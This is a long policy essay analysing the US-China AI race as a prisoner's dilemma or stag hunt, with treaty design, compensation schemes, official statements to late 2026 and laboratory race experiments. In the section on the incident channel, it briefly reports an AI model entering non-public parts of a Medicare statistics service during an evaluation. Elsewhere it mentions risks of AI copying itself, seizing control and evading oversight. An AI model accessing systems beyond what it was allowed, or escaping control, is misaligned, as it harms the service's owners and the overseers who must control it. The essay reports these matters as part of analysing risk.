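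The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, banned trade in them between members and non-members. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that this ban turned participation into a coordination game, since a country had more to lose by staying outside once most of its trading partners had joined. In 1990 the members also added a fund that paid poorer countries the extra cost of switching to substitutes. Its first three-year budget was 160 million dollars, with another 80 million available if countries such as China and India joined, and both did.

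The ozone fund could be small because substitutes for the chemicals existed and the fund only had to cover the difference in cost. No substitute for superintelligence would give a state the same lead. An AI treaty could copy the ozone treaty's trade ban more easily than its fund, for example by refusing chips to states that don't join, as MIRI proposes.

In his 1998 article *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, James Fearon argued that scholars had distinguished too sharply between the two kinds of problem. States nearly always face both bargaining and enforcement problems, he wrote, because they must agree on terms before anyone can enforce them. Expecting to deal with each other for a long time makes cheating less attractive but holding out for better terms more attractive. Two states in a stag hunt could therefore both want a treaty and still delay it for years while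 they argue over who gets what.

### When a government misreads the game

Suppose two governments both see a 15 percent risk, but each thinks the other is in a prisoner's dilemma. Each then assumes that its rival will race unless paid, so its trust in the rival falls towards zero and the compensation it needs to hold back rises towards 0.85. If neither can pay that much, both race and expect −1.35, although they could have had 0 for the cost of some inspections.

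Threats can make this mistake worse. A government that believes its rival is tempted to race may prepare to sabotage the rival's data centres, as both sides do in Root's first game. A rival that had intended to hold back will see these hostile preparations and trust the government less.

The opposite mistake is to offer only inspections to a state that sees a 5 percent risk. Once the inspectors report that its rival has stopped, that state races and gets 0.50. The government that trusted it gets −1.40, instead of the −0.45 it would have got by racing too. A treaty built on the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe would fail this way if one member thought the danger was small.

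On these numbers, each state loses more from a needless race (1.35) than a victim loses from misplaced trust (0.95). Governments still guard more carefully against misplaced trust, perhaps because it leaves one of them looking foolish while its rival wins, whereas nobody can prove afterwards that a race was needless. For a government that cannot tell which game it is in, inspections are the safer first step. They remove fear in a stag hunt and, if they detect cheating quickly, also reduce the temptation in a prisoner's dilemma. The inspected state can then receive any compensation still needed.

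Payments also give governments a reason to misstate their beliefs. A state that sees a 15 percent risk and trusts its rival would hold back without payment, but if it claims to see only 5 percent, it can ask for 0.50. Even when both governments are honest, payments reward the less worried one. If one sees a 15 percent risk and the other 5 percent, the first expects −1.35 without a deal, so it would willingly pay the second 0.50 to hold back.

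### Who can pay

When both states see a 5 percent risk, neither gains by buying off the other alone. A state that paid its rival 0.50 for mutual restraint would end at −0.50, which is worse than the −0.45 each gets from a mutual race. But each also needs a payment from the other, and two equal payments cancel out.

Suppose each state promises the other 0.60 for holding back. If both hold back, the payments cancel out. A state that races alone still owes its rival the 0.60, so its payoff falls from 0.50 to −0.10, while the payoff of the state that held back rises from −1.40 to −0.80.

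| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0, 0 | −0.80, −0.10 |
| A races | −0.10, −0.80 | −0.45, −0.45 |

The promised compensation turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and no one has to pay it if the treaty holds. Each state still has reason to fear that the other will defect, because it should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 78 percent likely to do the same. Promised compensation above 0.95 would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did.

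Andreoni and Varian tested mutual promises of this kind in a 1999 laboratory experiment. In their game, the first player gained 3 by defecting (the equivalent of racing) and the second gained 4, whether or not the other player cooperated, so the compensation needed for cooperation did not depend on trust. If each player promised the other one unit more than the other's gain from defecting, cooperation became the best choice for both. When players could make such promises, the rate of cooperation rose from 26 to 50 percent.

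*Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005) reports a harder test, in which the payment needed did depend on trust. In one of its games, the first player gained 12 by defecting against a cooperator and 20 by defecting against a defector. A promised payment of 16 was therefore enough only if she thought the other player was at least 50 percent likely to cooperate. Across three such games, cooperation rates were 11 to 18 percent without payments and 43 to 68 percent with them.

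Payments worked best when both players promised the same amount, and better when they narrowed the gap between the players' rewards from cooperating than when they widened it. If states behave like these students, a treaty that moves a leader and a laggard closer together is more likely to succeed than one that preserves the leader's full advantage.

Larger promises would have removed the need for trust, and they cost nothing when both sides cooperate. Charness and colleagues explain that players do not make them because, if the other player's promise is already large enough, a player can do better by cutting her own to the smallest amount that still works. In the running example, two self-interested states would settle on promises between 0.50 and 0.95, the range that leaves them in a stag hunt.

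Jackson and Wilkie (2000) are more pessimistic in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*. In their model, players can promise payments for any combination of actions, with full information, no costs and a court that enforces every promise. The players still do not always reach the outcome that is best for them together, because each uses promises to steer the other to its own advantage. For instance, a state might prefer to pay its rival to stop while continuing its own work.

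Countries that cannot win the race also have a reason to pay the racers not to race. If such a country would suffer as much from either racer's victory as the losing racer does, its expected payoff from a race at a 5 percent risk is −1.40. It could pay each racer 0.50 and still be 0.40 better off. Few such countries are rich enough, and each would rather let the others pay. But a group of them could contribute something near the crossover, where the compensation needed is small.

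### Promises that a winner could break

If two states promise to compensate each other, a state has to pay only if it races while its rival holds back. By then it may control a superintelligence, and nobody could make it pay. The rival knows this in advance, so a promise alone does not change the game.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* describes another kind of contract, in which the parties share rewards without having to specify each other's actions. This could suit AI, where racing may be hard to define in a treaty. In the running example at a 5 percent risk, two states that promised each other a little over 26 percent of whatever they ended up with would have no temptation to race alone. If they promised 50 percent, each would hold back whatever the other did. The winner could break this contract as easily as the other kind.

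A deposit solves the problem if the state pays it before it can race. Charness and colleagues compare their payments to performance bonds in construction, which a neutral third party holds in escrow until the work is done. Jackson and Wilkie expect bonding agents and binding adjudication to emerge wherever private side payments fail. But the United States and China have no higher authority to hold the money, which is also the obstacle to Tan's safety deposits.

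Rival states could instead hold each other's property as a deposit. The AI chips that Patell and Guest suggest placing abroad would serve this purpose if the rival hosted them. At a 5 percent risk, the deposit has to be worth at least 0.50 to its owner, or half the value of world dominance, and it is hard to think of any property worth that much. At a 9 percent risk, 0.10 is enough. Deposits are therefore most useful to states that are already close to a stag hunt.

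### Paying with access to AI

A state that leads in AI can offer its rivals some of its discoveries, which they may want more than money. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain like the one in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power, partly through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In the model, a laggard stops its research in exchange for the leader's older discoveries, while the leader continues its own research.

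In the model, any discovery may turn out to be the decisive breakthrough, and research by either state can cause accidents that harm both. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares one older discovery with the laggard, so the gap between the two states stays constant. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both go back to racing.

Stafford and Trager explain why money often fails where sharing technology works. A laggard can take a lump sum and continue the race. With regular payments, the laggard falls further behind while it waits, until the leader no longer has any reason to pay. A laggard that expects this will leave the deal before that point, so the leader would stop paying even earlier, and in the end neither signs. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep to the deal. Regular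 payments can still work if discoveries are rare, because the laggard can then expect many years of income.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind would rather try to overtake, and a leader three or more ahead is too sure of winning to share anything. If losing the race were only a quarter as bad, the leader wouldn't share at any gap. A worse defeat makes trust harder to secure in the running example, but here it makes the leader willing to share.

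Unlike mutual restraint, this bargain lets the leader keep racing, so b is 0 in the formula and the laggard needs P − S in compensation. At a 5 percent risk, that is 0.95 for a state with an even chance of winning and 0.19 for one with a 10 percent chance. The leader gains exactly 0.19 when a laggard with a 10 percent chance drops out, so the two states gain nothing jointly unless the exit also makes the world safer or saves money. If it lowers the risk from 5 to 4 percent, they gain 0.18 together. Technology-sharing therefore makes most sense when a second racer adds a lot of danger.

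Compensating a laggard with know-how can increase its temptation to cheat. Suppose that under a treaty that stops both states, a laggard that cheated would have a 40 percent chance of building superintelligence, and that nothing would change if it failed. At a 5 percent risk, cheating is worth 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.20. Know-how worth 0.25 to the laggard would be enough compensation if it left the laggard's chance of success unchanged, but if it raised that chance to 80 percent, cheating would be worth 0.40. A laggard that cheated would also keep what it had learned, whereas payments in instalments would stop, so only the know-how it had yet to receive would give it a reason to comply.

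Stafford and Trager examine a laggard that secretly does research while still receiving the leader's discoveries. If the research succeeds, the laggard may win, and if it fails, the laggard is no further behind. Cheating is sometimes in the laggard's interest, and a leader that expects cheating will not share its discoveries. But Stafford and Trager also find cases in which the laggard complies even though nobody can monitor it, for example when the breakthrough is far off or accidents would be very harmful.

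The nuclear record is mixed. The superpowers had largely agreed by the end of 1966 to ban the spread of nuclear weapons, but countries without them objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. The final 1968 treaty promised them the fullest possible exchange of civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. However, Stafford and Trager cite several studies finding that states that received civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons. One of these studies also finds that joining the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers helped only states that had joined a non-proliferation agreement.

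A leader can share the benefits of AI without sharing as much of the knowledge behind it. For example, it could let the laggard use its models over the internet while keeping the weights at home. This narrows the gap less than sharing the knowledge would, but the leader can cut off access at any time, and a laggard that has fallen far behind can no longer punish it for doing so. Regular payments have the same problem.

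The leader could also hand over chips that block forbidden training runs, like those Aarne and Petrie studied in 2025. A recipient would worry that the giver had hidden a way to switch them off. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in each device, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs disagree. The extra processor might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent. Since tampering with one device can be enough to extract a finished model, these chips work better for compensating a recipient with computing power than with models.

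A joint laboratory would share the results of AI development among its owners. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals for such laboratories. One would let only a joint laboratory use more than 10²³ computing operations to train a model, and another sets the limit at 10²⁴. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks only above 10²⁵, so both limits would move all frontier development into the laboratory. No member of the laboratory would be a laggard, so none would need compensation. But a member that left would take home what its scientists had learned, which would give it a better chance of winning a race than it had when it joined.

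### The price of giving up the race for good

At a 15 percent risk, a state that trusts its rival needs no compensation to join a pause. It may still demand compensation for promising never to build superintelligence, since the risk could later fall below the level at which the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose there is an even chance that researchers will cut the risk to 2 percent within ten years, and otherwise it stays at 15 percent. At 2 percent, racing alone is worth 0.80. If its rival is bound by the same promise, a state that permanently gives up the race therefore loses an option worth 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. A government that values a payoff ten years away at half would ask for 0.20 in compensation. The better the prospects for safety research, the more compensation a state will want for giving up the race permanently.

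The option to race is worth much less if the rival has it too. If the risk fell to 2 percent and both states raced, each would expect −0.18, so two states that both keep the option are worse off than two that both give it up. Mutual promises could cancel the price here as well, but neither state could have access to the deposit backing its promise until the ban ended.

A temporary pause avoids this cost, but each government then knows that its rival may race once the risk has fallen. Both have a reason to stockpile chips and train researchers in the meantime, and each will trust the other less when it sees this. They could instead agree on a permanent ban, with payments due only if the risk falls below an agreed level. They would owe nothing at first, but they would have to agree on who measures the risk, and the state hoping to be paid would have a reason to understate it.

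## What governments have said and done about the danger to themselves

A government that hopes for payment has a reason to understate the danger it sees in its own racing, but its public record is still the best evidence outsiders have. That record can contain four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest: statements that AI is dangerous, statements that a rival's AI is dangerous, statements that the government's own racing is dangerous, and decisions to give up speed, sales or military freedom to reduce that danger.

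A government can call AI dangerous in any of the games, because it would say so whether it saw a 2 percent risk or a 50 percent risk. Warnings about a rival's AI only make a state more nervous, or give it a reason to win the race if it thinks its own systems are safer. Only danger in a state's own racing makes racing alone less tempting. If a government accepts a loss to make its own programme safer, the size of that loss gives a rough lower bound on the risk it believes it is removing. In the running example, each percentage point of risk lowers a state's payoff in a mutual race by 0.09, so a government that gave up 0.09 to make its programme safer must think it is removing at least one point.

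### The United States

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop AGI. It asked Congress to fund the programme, let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI and data-centre companies, and have the Pentagon give AI orders the highest priority. The recommendation contains no warning about losing control of AGI. The commission's recommendations are not binding, but its comparison to the Manhattan Project has been popular. A year later, Donald Trump made the same comparison in the executive order launching the Genesis Mission, although that programme applies AI to scientific research and does not aim to build AGI.

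The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. Most of its proposals would speed up AI development, the building of data centres and exports of American AI. One short passage, however, concedes that the inner workings of frontier systems are poorly understood, which makes their behaviour hard to predict and the systems difficult to use in defence. The plan proposes research on control and on interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. But it treats the problem as an obstacle to using AI, and does not suggest slowing development while the research goes on.

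The plan also warns that the most powerful models may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons of mass destruction, and asks the Commerce Department's testing centre to examine rivals' models for security flaws. In September 2025, the centre reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on American models.

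Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same kind of argument on 20 November 2026, calling the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent. The government accepts that these controls reduce American chip makers' sales in order to slow China down, but a government worried about its own racing would have to restrain its own companies.

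Trump's remarks seldom go beyond the general danger. In September 2026 he played down the need to slow development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In November he told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) also quotes him as saying it has "some bad elements" that need careful management, and that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation". He would be unlikely to say this if he believed the risk of ruin was 15 percent, unless he was bargaining.

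Joe Biden's administration had gone a little further with an executive order in October 2023, which required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The reporting requirement put little burden on developers and slowed nobody down, so even this order is evidence only that the government thought AI was dangerous.

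Its nearest successor is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, the agreement on safety controls and audits mentioned earlier. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The administration evidently thinks that American systems need checks, which the Action Plan's writers did not say, but the accord is voluntary and contains no request to slow down.

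The accord did not lead to cooperation abroad either. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported both the accord and the rejection on 2 October, a week after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue on AI safety.

### China

Xi Jinping talks about the danger in graver terms. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI brings unprecedented risks and opportunities. He asked for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies, so that it stays "safe, reliable and controllable". China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 had already asked all countries to keep AI under human control, and Xi repeated the phrase at the White House in September 2026. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in July he called for shared governance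 rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai.

In 2024, a Chinese national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework. Its list of future risks includes AI systems that acquire resources by themselves, copy themselves and try to seize control from people. The 2025 version made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. The framework is guidance that companies do not have to follow.

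All of these statements are about AI in general. Among Chinese officials, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang came closest to calling the race itself dangerous. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he warned that disorderly competition between countries could turn AI into a "grey rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. The warning applies to every competitor, including China. Ding also compared safety to a car's brakes, without which a driver does not dare to accelerate. The comparison is sensible and common among engineers, but it treats safety as a way to develop AI faster.

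China's binding rules do place burdens on AI companies, but mostly for a purpose other than reducing this danger. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a company that offers a chatbot to the public may have to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm, and it must keep the chatbot's answers within political limits. The measures exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a superintelligence without being subject to these rules, as long as it kept the system to itself.

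China's funding and plans point towards faster AI development. In March 2025, the head of its planning agency announced a state fund that is meant to draw about 1 trillion yuan (138 billion dollars) into AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields over 20 years. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. In its proposals for the five-year plan that began in 2026, the Communist Party called for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. In Shenzhen, on the same day that he urged Trump to coordinate on safety, Xi told the assembled leaders that the digital economy and AI were "the engines of innovation-driven growth".

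This spending is weaker evidence of a race to superintelligence than its size suggests. AI Plus promotes adoption. A factory that uses a cheap model to inspect its products counts towards the target, without anyone losing control of AI. The chip programme is more ambiguous, since a country needs advanced chips for almost any AI strategy, and China would want its own as long as the United States restricts exports. Bessent says that China has placed few orders even for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it is allowed to buy, because it is trying to build its own supply. Buying fewer chips slows Chinese laboratories for now, but it is not a sign of restraint if the aim is self-sufficiency.

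Chinese documents discuss the danger of American AI less than American documents discuss the danger of Chinese AI. China usually complains about exclusion instead. In the 2023 initiative, for example, it opposed exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI. Calls for common rules also suit a country that is behind, whatever its leaders think of the risk.

### What the two governments have agreed

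American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who said that Trump and Xi agreed at the Beijing summit of May 2026 to open a dialogue on AI between their governments. The summit also set up bodies to manage trade, but one of them, the trade board, appears to leave AI and advanced chips "outside the room" along with Taiwan and military technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

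The first session under the new arrangement took place in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, during a round of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the Commerce Ministry's account, which covers the session in one sentence and reports no results. Holding the AI talks within the trade talks got them started quickly, but it may also tie them to the two countries' trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027.

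At the Washington summit, the US and Chinese governments announced a standing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which differ slightly. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with its next exchange by November, while the Chinese State Council described an "AI Dialogue" with its next exchange in November. Both said the purpose was to exchange views on "risks and benefits". Neither text includes a commitment to slow down, admit inspectors or limit any kind of system. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

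Bessent set out the American agenda on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping decisions subject to human judgment. He hoped the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen nine days later would advance the dialogue. China's public summary did not list those topics. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the November round.

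Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese foreign ministry said that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and that Trump wanted cooperation on "super intelligence", but it described no specific safety mechanism. No separate session between officials had been reported by 21 November, and it is unclear whether one took place before the month ended. The leaders plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

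The one concrete result Bessent reported was an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans must always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that no AI should launch a major military operation autonomously. This extends the nuclear understanding of 2024 to other weapons, and each side would give up some military freedom if it kept the promise. AsiaOne mentions no way to verify compliance. The promise covers how armies use AI, not how states develop it, so both states could keep it fully and still race as fast as they can. Bessent himself stressed that the competition was separate from the agreement and would not affect it.

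The incident channel is harder to judge, partly because much about it is undecided. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Christopher LaRoche, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. OpenAI disclosed that during a training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. This is a plausible test case, but the service was neither American nor Chinese, and it is unclear whether the channel would cover it.

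Even a well-designed channel would do little to show whether a rival is racing, because each government chooses what to report and would leave out a secret programme. The channel can make war by misunderstanding less likely, but the effect on the game is mixed. In the earlier example, a 5 percent chance of losing control and a 6 percent chance of war add up to just enough danger for a stag hunt. If the channel halves the danger of war, the total falls from 11 to 8 percent. A mutual race then yields −0.72, which is better than −0.99, but racing alone becomes worth 0.20 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Two governments that expect to race anyway should set up the channel, but they should not count it as a step towards restraint.

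The proposed exchange on testing may matter more. Trump and Xi seem, at least in public, to disagree about how great the danger is, and restraint is possible only if the lower of the two governments' estimates is high enough. If American and Chinese testers ran similar evaluations, their governments would have a common basis for estimating the risk. If both found that models evade oversight, the lower estimate could rise above the crossover, but the results could also show both sides that the danger is smaller than they feared. So far the exchange is only an American expectation.

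### Britain, the European Union and countries outside the race

The strongest joint statement on the subject is still the Bletchley Declaration, issued at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In it, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or problems of control. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, a smaller group without China promised to work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit in February 2025.

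The mood had changed by the Paris summit, which dropped "safety" from its name. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". China signed the closing declaration, which was mainly about inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. India hosted the fourth summit, called the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026 and focused it on access to AI and its uses in development.

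Countries that cannot win the race have the most to gain from a treaty, but judging by these summits, many of them would rather have a share of the technology. That preference is reasonable for a government that doubts superintelligence is coming, because missing out on useful AI is a certain loss, while a catastrophe caused by someone else is speculative. The warnings now come largely from companies. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the United Nations Security Council on the risks.

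Britain's research still reflects the concerns of the Bletchley summit more than its diplomacy does. The government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but the institute still studies how developers could lose control of their systems. Later that year it launched a £15 million fund, with foreign partners, for alignment research. The fund costs Britain little and slows nobody down, and a state racing at full speed would want this research just as much.

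The European Union has gone furthest in law. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The legislators named unintended problems of control and self-replicating models among these risks. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which requires them to assess four risks, including loss of control.

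These duties cost money and can delay a release, and Europe has frontier ambitions of its own, notably at the French company Mistral. The Act is therefore the clearest case of a government accepting a burden to reduce the danger from advanced AI, including AI built at home. But it is weak evidence of how a racing state behaves, because most of the burden falls on American companies and the Act exempts systems for military and national security purposes, which is where a race between states would end up. In the same month as the Paris summit, the Commission announced a plan to mobilise 200 billion euros of investment in AI.

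### How little of the record concerns a state's own racing

The next table places each item at the strongest kind of evidence it provides.

| Strongest evidence | United States | China | Joint, or elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four | The commission's AGI programme | AI Plus and the state fund | |
| AI is dangerous | Biden's order; the White House accord; Trump's remarks in Shenzhen | Xi's remarks; the safety framework; the generative AI rules | The summit declarations; the dialogue and incident channel; the military promise; British safety research |
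| A rival's AI is dangerous | The Action Plan; Bessent's warning and the chip controls | | |
| Its own racing is dangerous | | Ding's speech in Davos | |
| It accepts a cost to reduce that danger | | | The EU's AI Act |

Two of the sixteen entries reach the last two rows, and both barely qualify. Ding was speaking about competition in general and announced no restraint by China. The EU's lawmakers accepted a cost, but the EU is not one of the two leading racers. The United States and China have accepted no costs to make their own race safer. Governments have reasons to hide what they believe, so this does not prove that their leaders see no danger, but a negotiator can't rely on a fear that those leaders haven't acted on.

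The heads of two American companies have spoken more openly than their government about the danger of racing. ABC News reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, even though he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sam Altman scaled back development at OpenAI and wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". Both men were talking about their own companies' racing, and both accepted a competitive disadvantage. Trump did not take up the idea of a slowdown, although public concern about catastrophic risk was growing, so no common rule requires the companies' rivals to slow down too.

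## What racing behaviour can reveal about the game

Official statements reveal little about how governments weigh the danger, so many people judge by conduct instead. The United States and China are both developing AI quickly, which is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma but also with a stag hunt between states that distrust each other, because mutual racing is one of the stag hunt's two equilibria. Commentators nevertheless often take the racing as proof of a prisoner's dilemma.

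Suppose an observer thinks the two governments are equally likely to see a 5 percent risk, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, or a 15 percent risk, which makes it a stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, they are certain to race. In the stag hunt, they race only if they distrust each other, which the observer considers 80 percent likely. Seeing them race should raise the observer's probability of a prisoner's dilemma from 50 percent to just 56 percent. If both held back without inspectors or payments, that probability would fall to zero.

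The amount states spend is no better guide to which game they are playing. When its rival races, a state should be willing to pay up to P − S to stay in the race, which is 0.95 at a 5 percent risk and 0.85 at 15 percent. Racing does rule out a harmony game, at least as the state sees it.

Tan notes that the standard theory of investment predicts that an investor facing great uncertainty will wait, yet the United States and China are speeding up AI development while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. He argues that a state cannot escape a shared catastrophe by holding back alone. If so, a government may race just as hard when it sees a large risk as when it sees a small one.

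### Conduct that would tell the games apart

| Situation | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival races | races | races | races |
| The rival visibly restrains | races | restrains | races |
| A treaty binds the rival, but the state could cheat unseen | signs and cheats | signs and complies | signs and cheats |
| A treaty binds both states, and neither can cheat | signs | signs | refuses |

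Only the two middle rows distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, and in both the rival has already stopped racing. One state has to stop first, and at a 15 percent risk, a state that holds back while its rival races does 0.85 worse than if it had raced too. Neither superpower has tried stopping first with AI.

The Soviet Union's expansion of its biological weapons programme is consistent with either game. Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and three years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned such weapons but had no inspections. It then secretly expanded its own programme. A state would do this in a prisoner's dilemma, but it would also do it in a stag hunt if it took its rival's restraint for a trick. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed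 Nixon.

Willingness to accept mutual inspections is also ambiguous, because a state in a prisoner's dilemma wants a treaty that neither side can evade. Admitting inspectors without demanding equal access is stronger evidence of a stag hunt, since the state gives up the chance to cheat and gets nothing in return. Refusing inspections is weaker evidence of a prisoner's dilemma, since Iraq obstructed inspectors when it had nothing left to hide.

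Precautions that a state takes alone suggest that it fears its own programme only if they slow that programme down, because a government that wants to win also wants systems that work. A government that rejects a pause may prefer a mutual race, or it may distrust the inspections or hope for better terms. Repeating the offer with stronger inspections would test whether distrust was the reason.

### An AI race in the laboratory

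Experimenters set the payoffs themselves, so they know the game better than an observer of real states can. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired online participants as rival technology companies. Each round, a player chose safe development, which advanced the company by 1 step, or unsafe development, which advanced it by 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

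A player that won or tied could lose all its earnings to a setback if it had made unsafe choices. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum probability of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The next table shows the expected payoffs for players who always make the same choice, and the share of unsafe choices that real players made after the first round.

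| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (unsafe against safe) | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| R (both safe) | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| P (both unsafe) | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| S (safe against unsafe) | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Game | deadlock | stag hunt | stag hunt |
| Unsafe choices | 64% | 56% | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main prediction, that players would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, and a second hypothesis, that players' general taste for gambling would predict their choices. The data supported neither. By the formula for the critical belief, a player at 60 percent should choose safety only if the rival is at least 68 percent likely to do so, while at 90 percent a 3 percent chance is enough. Yet someone who watched only the choices could not have told these two races apart.

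The players could change their choice from round to round, however, which may explain much of their behaviour. When the maximum risk is 90 percent, a player who is unsafe in one round out of nine against a rival who is always safe wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent risk of a setback. The expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 for constant safety. A race that is a stag hunt for players who choose once can therefore still reward small amounts of cheating.

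Players at 10 percent made somewhat more unsafe choices than the other two groups, and the differences are statistically significant in simple comparisons. But the experimenters added that group later, and 69 percent of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The differences are no longer significant once the analysis adjusts for nationality and other characteristics.

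The effect in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, and falling behind raised them. This result is only just statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe choices.

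Copying the rival was the stronger effect. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round. But part of this may reflect pairs that were reckless throughout. In a model that allows each pair its own general level of recklessness, the odds ratio for a player who had just been safe is only about 1.3, just short of statistical significance.

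Both results fit the worries about national races, since copying is expected in a stag hunt and falling behind is a plausible reason for a state to take risks. They do not show that competition causes recklessness, because every participant had a rival. Participants' risks also endangered only themselves, whereas the danger that matters most between states is shared.

### How often players reach the better outcome

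Researchers have studied simpler stag hunts in the laboratory for longer. Charness tested one in the late 1990s for *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*. Pairs who could not communicate coordinated on the better outcome only 16 percent of the time. When one player could send the other a non-binding message, they did so between 38 and 86 percent of the time. Coordination was high when senders chose their message before their action.

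The game theorist Robert Aumann had doubted that such messages could help. In the game he considered, a player gains if the other hunts stag, even if it hunts hare itself, so it will promise to hunt stag whatever it plans to do. The same holds in the running example at a 15 percent risk, where a racing state gets −0.50 if its rival holds back and −1.35 if its rival races too. Charness's results show that people often trust and keep such promises anyway, though other experiments with similar payoffs support Aumann. Strangers playing for small sums may also be more reluctant to lie than governments are.

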